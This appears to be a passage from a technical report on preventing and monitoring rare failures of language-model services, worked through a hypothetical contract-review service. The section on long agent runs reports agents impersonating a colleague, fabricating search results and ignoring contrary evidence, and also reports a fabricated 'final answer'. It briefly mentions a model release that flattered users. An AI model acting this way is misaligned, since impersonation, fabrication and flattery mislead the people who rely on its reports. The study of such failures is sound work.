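Griffin and Burns recommend sorting the measurements into categories, fitting each one separately and using the highest forecast. Guet, Santinelli and Morio (2017), in *On the Representativity of Execution Time Measurements*, likewise look for estimates that cover every operating mode of a program. For the contract service, the obvious categories are the length bands. Very long contracts make up 1% of traffic, so a test of 1,000 of them would have an 86% chance of including a large scan. The forecast would also extrapolate less, because a million requests include about 10,000 very long contracts, only ten times as many as in the test.

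The service could also test the forecast on a larger sample by fitting the line to 1,000 contracts, predicting the highest failure probability among 10,000 others, and then running those. A result far above the forecast would suggest that the tail bends or that a separate failure region exists. A good match is weaker evidence, because 10,000 contracts have only an 18% chance of including a large scan. By the zero-failure rule, the service would need about 150,000 contracts to raise that chance to 95%. One answer per contract would usually be enough to expose a region where 90% of answers fail, and generating the answers would cost about $5,500 at the earlier prices, plus grading.

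The service can also refit the line with the top 20 or 50 scores instead of ten. If the forecast changes a lot, the data don't support a single line. The service should check that the highest scores come from unrelated documents, because ten questions about one badly scanned agreement could supply all ten points. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) doesn't count extrapolated running times as estimates if the measurements depend on one another or the fit fails.

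After release, the service can check the forecast against live requests. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest f(x) found so far and updating the line as new evidence comes in. Ordinary traffic produces only one answer per request, so the service would have to rerun suspicious contracts many times to estimate their f(x). Suppose a customer reports a severe misreading within the first 100,000 contracts, and the same misreading occurs in 18 of 20 reruns. Then a forecast of 1.7% for the worst contract can't be right. The service should put large scans in their own category and test more of them before relying on another forecast.

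## Designing the system to prevent or catch rare failures

The simplest fix for the large scans that the contract service misreads is to stop accepting them, which would bring its rate of severe misreadings back within the limit. Few other kinds of failure-prone input are so easy to recognise without running the model. For the rest, an engineer has to change what the model reads, ask it the same question more than once, compare the answers of two models, check the answer, or hand the question to someone else.

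### Narrowing the permitted inputs

An input check removes a whole failure region, but only if someone has found the region and a program can recognise it before the model runs. File type, language and token count are easy to check, but detecting two conflicting amendments requires much of the reading that the service is meant to do.

Refusing contracts loses business. The system may refuse at most 2% of contracts in each length band, so it can't refuse every very long contract, but refusing only the large scans turns away 0.2% of the very long contracts.

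The same check can stop documents from losing pages unnoticed. If a file doesn't fit in the context window, some software drops the overflow and sends the rest. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) points out that this produces no error signal, because nothing in the model's input shows that text is missing. The service should refuse a file that is too long instead of trimming it. Customers may respond by splitting the file themselves, which introduces other errors.

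### Shortening or splitting the context

Removing irrelevant text should prevent some failures caused by length and by competing statements, but the gain may be modest. In the pseudo-word experiment, even very short filler changed some answers, and short and long filler affected mostly different questions. Shortening the context may therefore fix some answers and break others.

Splitting a document keeps all the text but can separate clauses that belong together. In the 180-page supply agreement described earlier, an attached amendment cuts the notice period in section 31 from 90 days to 30. If the service splits the agreement into six parts and asks the model about each one separately, the part with section 31 will produce the outdated answer "90 days", supported by an accurate quotation.

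If an answer depends on k clauses, and each is equally likely to be in any of m parts, the chance that one part contains them all is

1 / m^(k − 1)

If a document is split into six equal parts and its clauses are placed at random, the chance that two given clauses fall in the same part is 17%, and for three clauses it is 3%. Real clauses are not placed at random, but amendments often come at the end, far from what they amend. Overlapping the parts helps only with clauses that are close together.

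A safer design has the model read in two passes, first extracting every passage that might matter from each part, then answering from the collected passages. This takes little more computation than reading the document once. But if the first pass finds each relevant clause 99% of the time, an answer that needs three clauses will lack at least one about 3% of the time, which is the service's current failure rate on very long contracts. Splitting the document works best for questions such as "list every payment date", where each part can contribute a piece of the answer.

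### Repeating the question and voting

Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer removes random errors, like System A's, and keeps systematic ones, like System B's.

Most services have both kinds of error. Suppose the contract service always misreads 1.5% of very long contracts and has a 1.5% chance of a random error on each of the others, for a total of about 3%. If each answer is either right or wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is the chance that a single answer is wrong. This reduces random errors to 0.07% and the total to about 1.6%. Five votes reduce the total to about 1.5%, but more votes cannot bring it below that because the service misreads the same contracts every time, so it still misses its 1% limit. Three votes also triple the model cost, from $1 to $3 per very long contract at the prices assumed earlier.

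Majority voting raises the failure rate on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If the model fails 60% of the time on a contract, a majority vote over three answers fails 65% of the time, and a vote over 21 answers fails 83% of the time. Voting also requires answers short enough to compare, such as a notice period rather than a summary.

### Varying the input

To escape a systematic error, the system can change the input slightly before trying again. Ammann and Knight called this data diversity and proposed two designs. A retry block runs the program, tests the result, and, if the test fails, alters the input and tries again. An N-copy system runs several copies on altered inputs and takes a vote on the results.

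They tried the retry block on seven known faults in their radar programs. Because radar has limited precision, they could move each point a tiny distance in a random direction without changing what the data meant. The coordinates ran from −40 to 40. The table gives the share of each fault's failures that remained:

| Fault | One retry, moved by 0.001 | One retry, moved by 0.1 | Three retries, moved by 0.1 |
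|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fault 7.1 | 92% | 26% | 3% |
| Fault 9.1 | 99% | 39% | 7% |
| Fault 6.2 | 100% | 87% | 75% |

The size of the failure region probably explains much of the difference. Fault 6.2 has the large region that the researchers could map in steps of 0.2, so moving an input by 0.1 often leaves it inside the region. One of the four eliminated faults has the region that had to be mapped in steps of one millionth. Data diversity therefore works best on very small regions, which testing is also most likely to miss. The results assume a perfect test for wrong answers, which the contract service doesn't have.

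For a language model, the altered input could have reordered attachments, a reworded question or less irrelevant text. Nobody knows how wide a language model's failure regions are, so a developer has to test which changes help. Each change must also leave the correct answer unchanged.

Taking a majority vote over altered inputs can still give the wrong answer. When the tester varied the 180-page supply agreement, most runs gave the wrong notice period. Some answers changed when the tester reordered the attachments, which was a useful signal. It is therefore safer to look more closely when runs disagree than to accept the majority answer.

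### Independently written programs that failed together

Ammann and Knight's radar programs came from a well-known test of another defence, N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs every version and chooses the output by vote. Engineers proposed it in the late 1970s, hoping that separate teams would make different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost long limited the method's use, and that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models write code cheaply.

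John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked alone from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that determines from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

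Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such inputs, which is about 100 standard deviations below the observed number.

Some mistakes were easy to make independently. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only one of these. About half of the 45 faults involved at least two programs. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain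 them.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, by the same researchers, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for a group of three. That is nearly a twentyfold improvement, but it would have been roughly 600-fold if the versions had failed independently.

The reply responds to criticism from Algirdas Avižienis, who helped develop N-version programming and co-wrote the taxonomy of faults and failures, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment measured a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six versions, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

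Knight and Leveson responded that coincident failures matter more than identical faults, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their critics had not published the failure rates needed to test independence, and the critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs, written with a method similar to the critics', also rejected the hypothesis that failures are independent.

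Knight and Leveson are more convincing on the narrow question of independence. The dispute didn't settle how much a stricter process would reduce shared failures, and their experiment used small programs for one application. They asked engineers not to calculate the reliability of N-version programming as if the versions failed independently, but they never claimed that the technique was useless.

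Engineers can't easily measure shared failures in very reliable systems either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no shared failure. Someone who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate three system failures per 100 million hours, a rate more than 300 times too low.

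### The common-cause sum

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. Suppose two components each fail one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each component's failures come from a cause they share:

shared failures: 10% × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000

coincidences among the rest: (90% × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1 in 1.2 million

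The total is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the figure for independent components. Adding a third component with the same shared cause would hardly lower the total.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an equivalent formula for two language models. If the models fail with probabilities p_1 and p_2 and their failures have correlation ρ, then

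P(both fail) = p_1 × p_2 + ρ × √(p_1(1 − p_1) × p_2(1 − p_2))

For two models that each fail one time in 1,000, it gives:

| Correlation of failures | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The rarer the individual failures, the more the correlation between them matters. If each failure occurs 1 time in 1,000, even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures 11 times as frequent as they would be if the failures were independent.

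### Using a second model

Adding a second model might help, because Zhang and colleagues found in their pseudo-word experiment that irrelevant text disturbed different questions in different models. But several studies of models' errors have found that models often fail on the same inputs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

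In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

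Large pools of models can also fail on the same inputs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A system that picks one of the models' answers would get all 17 wrong. Correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.1%, so testing models in pairs can understate how often a whole pool fails. However, 17 is a small number of problems, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

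These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each model's accuracy without filler, which removed the effect of questions that are hard for every model. The other studies counted errors directly, including those on hard questions. A second model should therefore catch many failures caused by irrelevant text but fewer of those caused by a difficult clause.

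Suppose two models each misread 3% of very long contracts. Half of each model's failures are on difficult contracts that both misread, and the other half are on contracts where irrelevant text misled only that model. Comparing the models' answers exposes all the failures in the second half. If the models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the difficult contracts, 0.9% of very long contracts still get an undetected wrong answer, which is just within the 1% limit. If they did so on 87%, the rate measured on Colombian law, the figure would be 1.3%, which is over the limit.

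Picking a second model from another developer may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals. With one kind of probe, pairing different model families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a second model for its accuracy can help more than choosing it for its difference from the first.

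Every step leading to the two models' answers also has to be separate. If the same software drops pages from a scan before either model receives it, both will misread the contract in the same way. Shared instructions and a shared search step create the same risk.

A second model is more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting on the correct output. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Both systems could respond to a disagreement without determining which program was right.

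Disagreements can also help engineers find faults. In the 1987 report that also contains the data-diversity paper, Susan Brilliant and Knight found that pairs of faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare. Far more often, two faults gave the same wrong output on some inputs and failed separately on others, where comparing outputs could expose them.

### Checking the output

Ordinary programs can confirm, with little computation, that a quoted clause appears in the contract, that a date exists and that a list of payments adds up. These checks catch invented quotations and bad arithmetic, but not the overlooked amendment, because the 90-day figure does appear in section 31.

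Another check is to ask the model about a claim and its opposite. The service could ask whether the notice period is at least 60 days, and separately whether it is less than 60 days. If the model answers yes to both, the service can tell that it made a mistake without anyone reading the contract. The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues use the same idea to detect errors that two models share. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers.

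A third option is a judge model that reads the contract and the answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The developer therefore has to measure the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, as with any grader. A judge that reads the whole contract roughly doubles the model cost.

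### Errors in long agent runs

When an agent takes many steps, a check on the final answer may come too late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traces the errors in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. It describes one agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply.

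Errors usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the 88 runs where their position could be measured. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the errors were bad decisions made with adequate information, 26% were fabrications such as an invented search result, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped.

In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 60 of them. In 41 of those 60, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Retries and new plans didn't help much. A response followed in 34 runs, but no response fully removed the false belief, so a new plan often led back to the same problem.

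The researchers then judged which checks could have detected each error and reached the part of the system that it affected:

| Check | Share of the 95 runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Goals, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 67% |
| Comparing beliefs with the actual files, pages or data before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that stall | 40% |
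| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have made the same error.

These percentages are judgments about what a check could have reached, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the checks in place. Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and no people annotated the same runs for comparison. Some runs did have an earlier human label marking the decisive step, and in 59% of those, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it. The study also covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often each check would have interrupted a successful one.

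For an agent that reviews contracts, the results favour checking notes when the agent writes them, because every later step may rely on an early note such as "no amendments". The service could require a page reference for each note and have a second model search the attachments before the agent continues.

### Abstaining and passing the question to a person

A system that detects a problem also needs a fallback to send the question to. Models' stated confidence is a weak guide to which answers are wrong, so it is probably better to trigger the fallback when different models, or different versions of the input, produce conflicting answers.

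In the two-model example, the answers would differ on about 3.6% of very long contracts, or three or four a day. If a lawyer spent two hours reviewing each of these, the reviews would cost about $860 a day, and the second model would cost another $100. Undetected failures would fall from 3 a day to 0.9. At the invented cost of $5,000 per failure, that would save about $10,500 a day before these costs, if the lawyer gets the flagged contracts right.

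Abstention doesn't catch errors when every check agrees on the same wrong answer. It also delays answers, and a sudden rise in disagreements could overwhelm the reviewers. Reviewers make mistakes too, and Vinay warns that confident, fluent text encourages people to skip verification. Showing the lawyer both answers and the clauses behind them gives her a specific conflict to resolve, which should make her less likely to approve the first answer out of habit.

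### Falling back to a simpler method

If no lawyer is available, the service could fall back on a keyword search that lists every passage mentioning notice or termination. A keyword search can't misread a clause, but it misses passages with unusual wording and leaves the customer to interpret the ones it finds. The list is safe to provide only if the customer knows that it isn't an answer.

Fallbacks cause new failures when they run silently. Vinay describes systems that save money by switching to a weaker model, cutting the input or reusing stored answers, all of which can lower accuracy without triggering an alert. Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case in a public collection of failed runs. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent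 had produced.

A fallback seldom runs, so ordinary testing may rarely run it either. Suppose the contract service uses an older model for 0.1% of requests, that model fails on 5% of them, and one in ten of those failures is severe. The fallback alone would cause a severe failure on one request in 200,000, more than the one in 365,000 allowed for the entire service. Developers therefore need to force the fallback to run during testing and measure its failure rate separately.

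## Monitoring after release and tracing incidents

A service that passed its tests can start to fail later when users send different documents or an engineer changes a server, a setting or a line of instructions. Monitoring has to detect such failures, trace them to a cause and limit how many users they reach. The methods for language models are still immature. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US standards agency NIST. They found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but few validated methods. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, cite a 2024 survey in which half of the machine-learning practitioners did not monitor their model's performance in production.

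### Why wrong answers trigger no alert

Standard monitoring counts error codes and measures response times, but a request that produces a wrong answer about a contract still returns a success code and takes no longer than one that produces a correct answer. Response times are also hard to interpret because summarizing several hundred pages takes much longer than writing a short reply, even when nothing is wrong.

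*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Of the severe incidents studied in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output, which users often noticed first. Part of the gap may exist because 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview.

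A supplier's changes to a model can go unnoticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes developers who found in March 2023 that GPT-4 followed instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired.

Complaints matter, but they are a biased sample of failures. People report only the errors they notice, and a wrong date in a fluent answer is easy to miss. Errors also go unreported when software passes an answer straight to another program without anyone reading it. Positive feedback can mislead too. Murphy and Underwood recall an OpenAI release that flattered its users, partly because earlier feedback had rewarded behaviour that pleased people in the short term.

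### What to record for each request

An engineer can trace a failure only to something that the service recorded when it happened. For the contract service, a useful log would contain:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Token count and number of earlier turns | Failures that become more common with length |
| Pages or sections that the answer cites | Amendments that the model regularly overlooks |
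| Versions of the model, the standing instructions and the document software | The change that started the trouble |
| Server group and type of hardware | A fault in one part of the infrastructure |
| Reasoning setting, and any trimming or summarising of the context | Answers produced with less reasoning or missing text |
| Session, and time since its previous request | Failures that keep hitting the same user |
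| Retries and fallbacks | Answers that came from a weaker method |

The cited pages show where the model found its evidence, which may not be where the deciding clause was. But if answers about very long contracts suddenly stop citing the last quarter of the document, something has probably changed.

The version is harder to record when another company runs the model. Murphy and Underwood point out that "GPT-4o" at 16:18 may differ from "GPT-4o" at 18:16, because the provider can change the instructions or safety filters without changing the name.

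These records contain no contract text, so the service can keep them longer and show them to more engineers than it could the contracts.

### Auditing a sample of answers

The service needs a random sample of graded answers to estimate its failure rate, and a targeted one to find failures quickly. It can combine the two by selecting at random within each length band but at different rates. Suppose it grades 1% of short contracts, 5% of medium ones and half of the very long ones. Over 30 days, it would expect these results:

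| Contract length | Answers graded | Expected failures found | Weight | Estimated failures in all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2,700 | 2.7 | 100 | 270 |
| Medium | 1,350 | 4.05 | 20 | 81 |
| Very long | 1,500 | 45 | 2 | 90 |
| All | 5,550 | 51.75 | | 441 |

Each weight is 1 divided by the share of contracts graded. The total of 441 failures works out to 14.7 a day, which is the service's true rate. At about 185 answers a day, a program or model would do most of the grading, and lawyers would check the answers it flags and a random share of those it accepts.

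The service should also grade answers that look suspicious, such as those a customer complained about or two models disagreed on. Their selection probability is unknown, so they can't be weighted or counted towards the failure rate. Grading them is still the quickest way to discover a kind of failure that nobody has listed.

### How the right comparison finds a small fault

Suppose the contract service is running at its limit of 0.2% failures when a fault hits 0.8% of its requests and raises their failure rate to 5%. The overall rate becomes 99.2% × 0.2% + 0.8% × 5% = 0.238%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates p_1 and p_2, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about this many graded answers on each side:

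n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

The result depends heavily on which two groups the tester compares:

| | All requests, before and after | Affected server group and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | 0.2% and 0.238% | 5% and 0.2% |
| Graded answers needed on each side | About 230,000 | About 170 |
| Time to collect them at 10,000 requests a day | 23 days for each period | About two days |
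| Lawyers' cost at $30 an answer | $14 million | $10,000 |

The formula is only approximate when failures are so few, but the difference between the groups is clear. The tester would expect eight or nine failures among 170 answers from the affected group and probably none among 170 others.

An overly coarse log or a purely random sample can undo this advantage. If the log records only the data centre, and the affected servers belong to one that handles 10% of all requests, the comparison needs about 4,200 answers on each side. A purely random sample would need about 21,000 answers to include 170 from the affected group. The service should therefore grade some answers from every server group, however little traffic the group receives.

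In practice, nobody knows in advance which group is at fault. Comparing 20 groups at once requires a stricter test for each one to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. This raises the number of answers needed to about 320 per group, or 6,400 in all, which is still less than 3% of 230,000.

The same records make complaints far more informative. If one in 20 customers who receive a wrong answer reports it, the fault raises the number of complaints from about 1 a day to 1.2, which nobody would notice. But over 25 days, about five complaints would come from the affected server group, which would normally produce 0.2. OpenAI's team for Codex, its coding agent, took this approach in October 2025 after users said the product had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team linked each report to the exact hardware that had handled the request and began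 sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The team also tested each type of hardware separately, found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines.

That investigation found no single large cause, but one of its smaller findings concerns long contexts. When a Codex session nearly fills the context window, the software has the model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose, and more sessions were using them over time. The shift to longer sessions could therefore lower average quality without any change to the model.

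### Alarms that a team can check every day

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing an alarm threshold. The alarm goes off the first time a running statistic passes the threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

Control charts, a method from manufacturing, plot the number of failures in each period against a fixed limit. If the contract service grades 1,000 random answers a week and the failure rate is 0.2%, it will find two failures a week on average. A common limit is three standard deviations above the expected number, so here seven or more failures would trigger an alarm. Chance alone would trigger it in about one week in 220. But if the failure rate doubled, the alarm would go off in only 11% of weeks, and the fault in the example would trigger it in about 1%.

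A cumulative score is better at detecting small or local changes because it carries evidence over from one answer to the next. To look for a rise from 0.2% to 5% in one server group, the service starts a score at 1 and updates it after each graded answer:

- A failure multiplies the score by 5% / 0.2% = 25.
- A correct answer multiplies it by 95% / 99.8%, or about 0.95.
- If the score falls below 1, it goes back to 1.
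- If the score reaches 10,000, the alarm goes off.

With this threshold, a healthy service will grade an average of at least 10,000 answers between false alarms. After the fault begins, the alarm will go off once the service has graded about 80 answers from the affected group. If the service grades 20 answers a day from each of ten server groups, it will detect the fault in about four days and have a false alarm at most once every 50 days on average. If it instead draws 200 answers a day at random from all traffic, fewer than two a day will come from the affected group, and detection will take more than seven weeks.

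Teams often monitor a released model by rerunning an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrives. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall risk soon exceeds the nominal 5%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated such a test after every new observation in a stream of grades with no underlying change, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that Netflix developers kept rerunning tests on software releases that were designed for a single use. They replaced these with sequential tests, which keep the risk of a false alarm below a chosen level however often someone checks the results. In one release, the new test detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it detected a fall in successful starts after 11 seconds. The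 old method would have needed at least 30 minutes.

The contract service can't expect to detect problems within seconds as Netflix does, because its answers have to be graded, while Netflix's devices report every video start automatically. But the service can still compare whole distributions instead of averages, as Lindon and colleagues do at Netflix. A release can make the longest delays longer without changing the average, and people with slow connections suffer most from that.

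Pooling can also hide failures in language-model monitoring. In Li's experiments, when quality fell on only one topic, a monitor that combined all topics never detected the drop at any of the three grading budgets tested, while a monitor that scored each topic separately detected it with the same budgets.

To reduce human grading, some monitors combine a few human grades with many automatic ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a small question-answering model that began to receive prompts it couldn't answer. The automatic grades shortened the delay before the alarm, and false alarms stayed below the 15% target. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a similar monitor as ready-made software, but its guarantee requires enough human grades in each batch for the estimate to follow roughly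 a bell curve. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a batch of 100 human grades usually contains no failures, so meeting this condition would take thousands of grades per batch.

### When the grader changes

A model that grades answers can change without notice, just like the model it grades. A stricter grader makes a healthy service look worse, and a more lenient one can hide a real decline.

Li's solution is a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The current grader regularly regrades them alongside its normal work. Because the answers and human grades stay the same, any shift in the gap between the grader's grades and the human ones must come from a change in the grader. Li tested this by switching the grader from one version of Gemini to another, using 200 fixed answers, with one graded after every five live answers. The monitor identified the grader as the source of the change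 in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on a second, and never identified the product as the source. With 50 fixed answers, one after every 20 live ones, it detected the switch in only 7% of runs.

The speed of the check also matters. When Li used an artificially harsher grader and the smaller set of fixed answers, the main alarm usually went off before the check detected the change in the grader, and the monitor wrongly attributed the failures to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The remedy was to regrade the fixed answers more often and wait for the result before assigning a cause. If failures rise in the contract service, its operators should therefore check the grader before rolling back the product.

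### Canary releases

A canary release sends a small share of traffic to a new version first. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail, so the error budget lasts much longer than it would in a full release. But if engineers monitor only the overall failure rate, that 1% may look like ordinary noise. Google therefore recommends separate figures for the old and new versions.

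It also recommends running both versions at the same time rather than comparing the service before and after a change. Monday's traffic differs from Sunday's, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that difference from the effect of the release. Canaries also shouldn't overlap, since each can contaminate the results of the others.

Canaries work less well for language models. Murphy and Underwood note that a model's behaviour depends strongly on what its users do, which changes over time, so a canary that runs long enough to give clear evidence can delay releases. Rare, long inputs make this worse. A 5% canary of the contract service would receive about five very long contracts a day. Detecting a rise in their failure rate from 3% to 8% takes about 320 graded answers from each version, or more than two months of canary traffic. Sending half of the very long contracts to the new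 version would cut this to about a week, but a bad release would affect ten times as many of the customers who submit them.

Copying traffic to the new version avoids exposing customers to its answers. Both versions answer the same request, the customer receives only the old version's answer, and a lawyer reviews the cases where the two disagree. Google calls this teeing and warns that the two versions can affect each other if they share something such as a cache. The method suits a service that only answers questions. An agent that sends emails or edits files would need a simulated environment, because otherwise both versions would carry out each task.

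### Fixed tests on live servers

Regularly running a fixed set of contracts with confirmed answers on the servers customers use can detect faults without new grading by lawyers. At the prices assumed earlier, running 200 average contracts on each of ten server groups costs about $74. A group that fails on 5% of the contracts would produce about ten errors, while a healthy group would produce fewer than one. The test detects only faults that affect the kinds of contract and session it contains, so it can supplement the audit sample but not replace it.

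Cheaper tests can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose entire prompt is the letter "x". The tester requests one token of output and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens, then compares the averages of these probabilities over time. Averages are necessary because the probabilities vary with the hardware and the other requests the server is processing, even when the model has not changed.

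In tests on small open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 live endpoints (addresses where providers offer their models) for more than four months and found over 30 likely changes. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by searching for prompts whose answers shift noticeably after a tiny change to the model.

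A one-letter prompt reveals little about how a model handles long documents. The service also routes it like any other short request, so if a fault affects 0.8% of requests, 24 probes a day will hit it about once every five days. A provider can send probes directly to each server group, which its customers usually can't do.

### Rolling back and repairing the damage

Engineers usually restore the previous version before they understand the fault. Chen and colleagues found that bugs in code caused 21.5% of the severe generative-AI incidents they studied, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code, because rollbacks and other quick measures end the harm sooner. A rollback is possible only if the old version is still available. Murphy and Underwood warn that building a replacement model can take months, and even revised instructions may need days or weeks of testing.

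Restoring the old version doesn't correct the wrong answers that customers already have. After an alarm, the contract service could work through these steps:

1. Return the affected traffic to the last version that passed its checks.
2. Confirm from the log that requests are really reaching that version.
3. Use the log to list every request that the fault may have affected.
4. Rerun those contracts, and tell each customer whose answer changes.
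5. Add the contracts that failed to the fixed test set.

If the fault in the example lasted 30 days, it would have affected 2,400 requests and caused about 120 wrong answers. Rerunning all 2,400 contracts would cost about $90. Without a record of which server group handled each request, the service would have to rerun all 300,000 contracts from that month, for about $11,000, and the few corrections would be hard to find among the many answers that changed by chance.

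### Three overlapping faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three separate infrastructure faults made Claude models worse for several weeks. Anthropic runs these models on three kinds of hardware and offers them directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error begins to affect 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model |
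| 25–26 August | Two more faults enter through new deployments |
| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change makes the routing error more frequent |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, the error affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Anthropic rolls back the change that was corrupting output |
| 4 September | It deploys a routing fix and rolls back the third fault for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | It rolls back the third fault for Opus 3 |
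| 16 September | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud |

The first fault sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming million-token context window, and those servers gave worse answers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Misrouting was far rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's.

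Some users encountered the fault repeatedly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the server that had handled the earlier one. As with System B at the start of this report, some customers therefore got many bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

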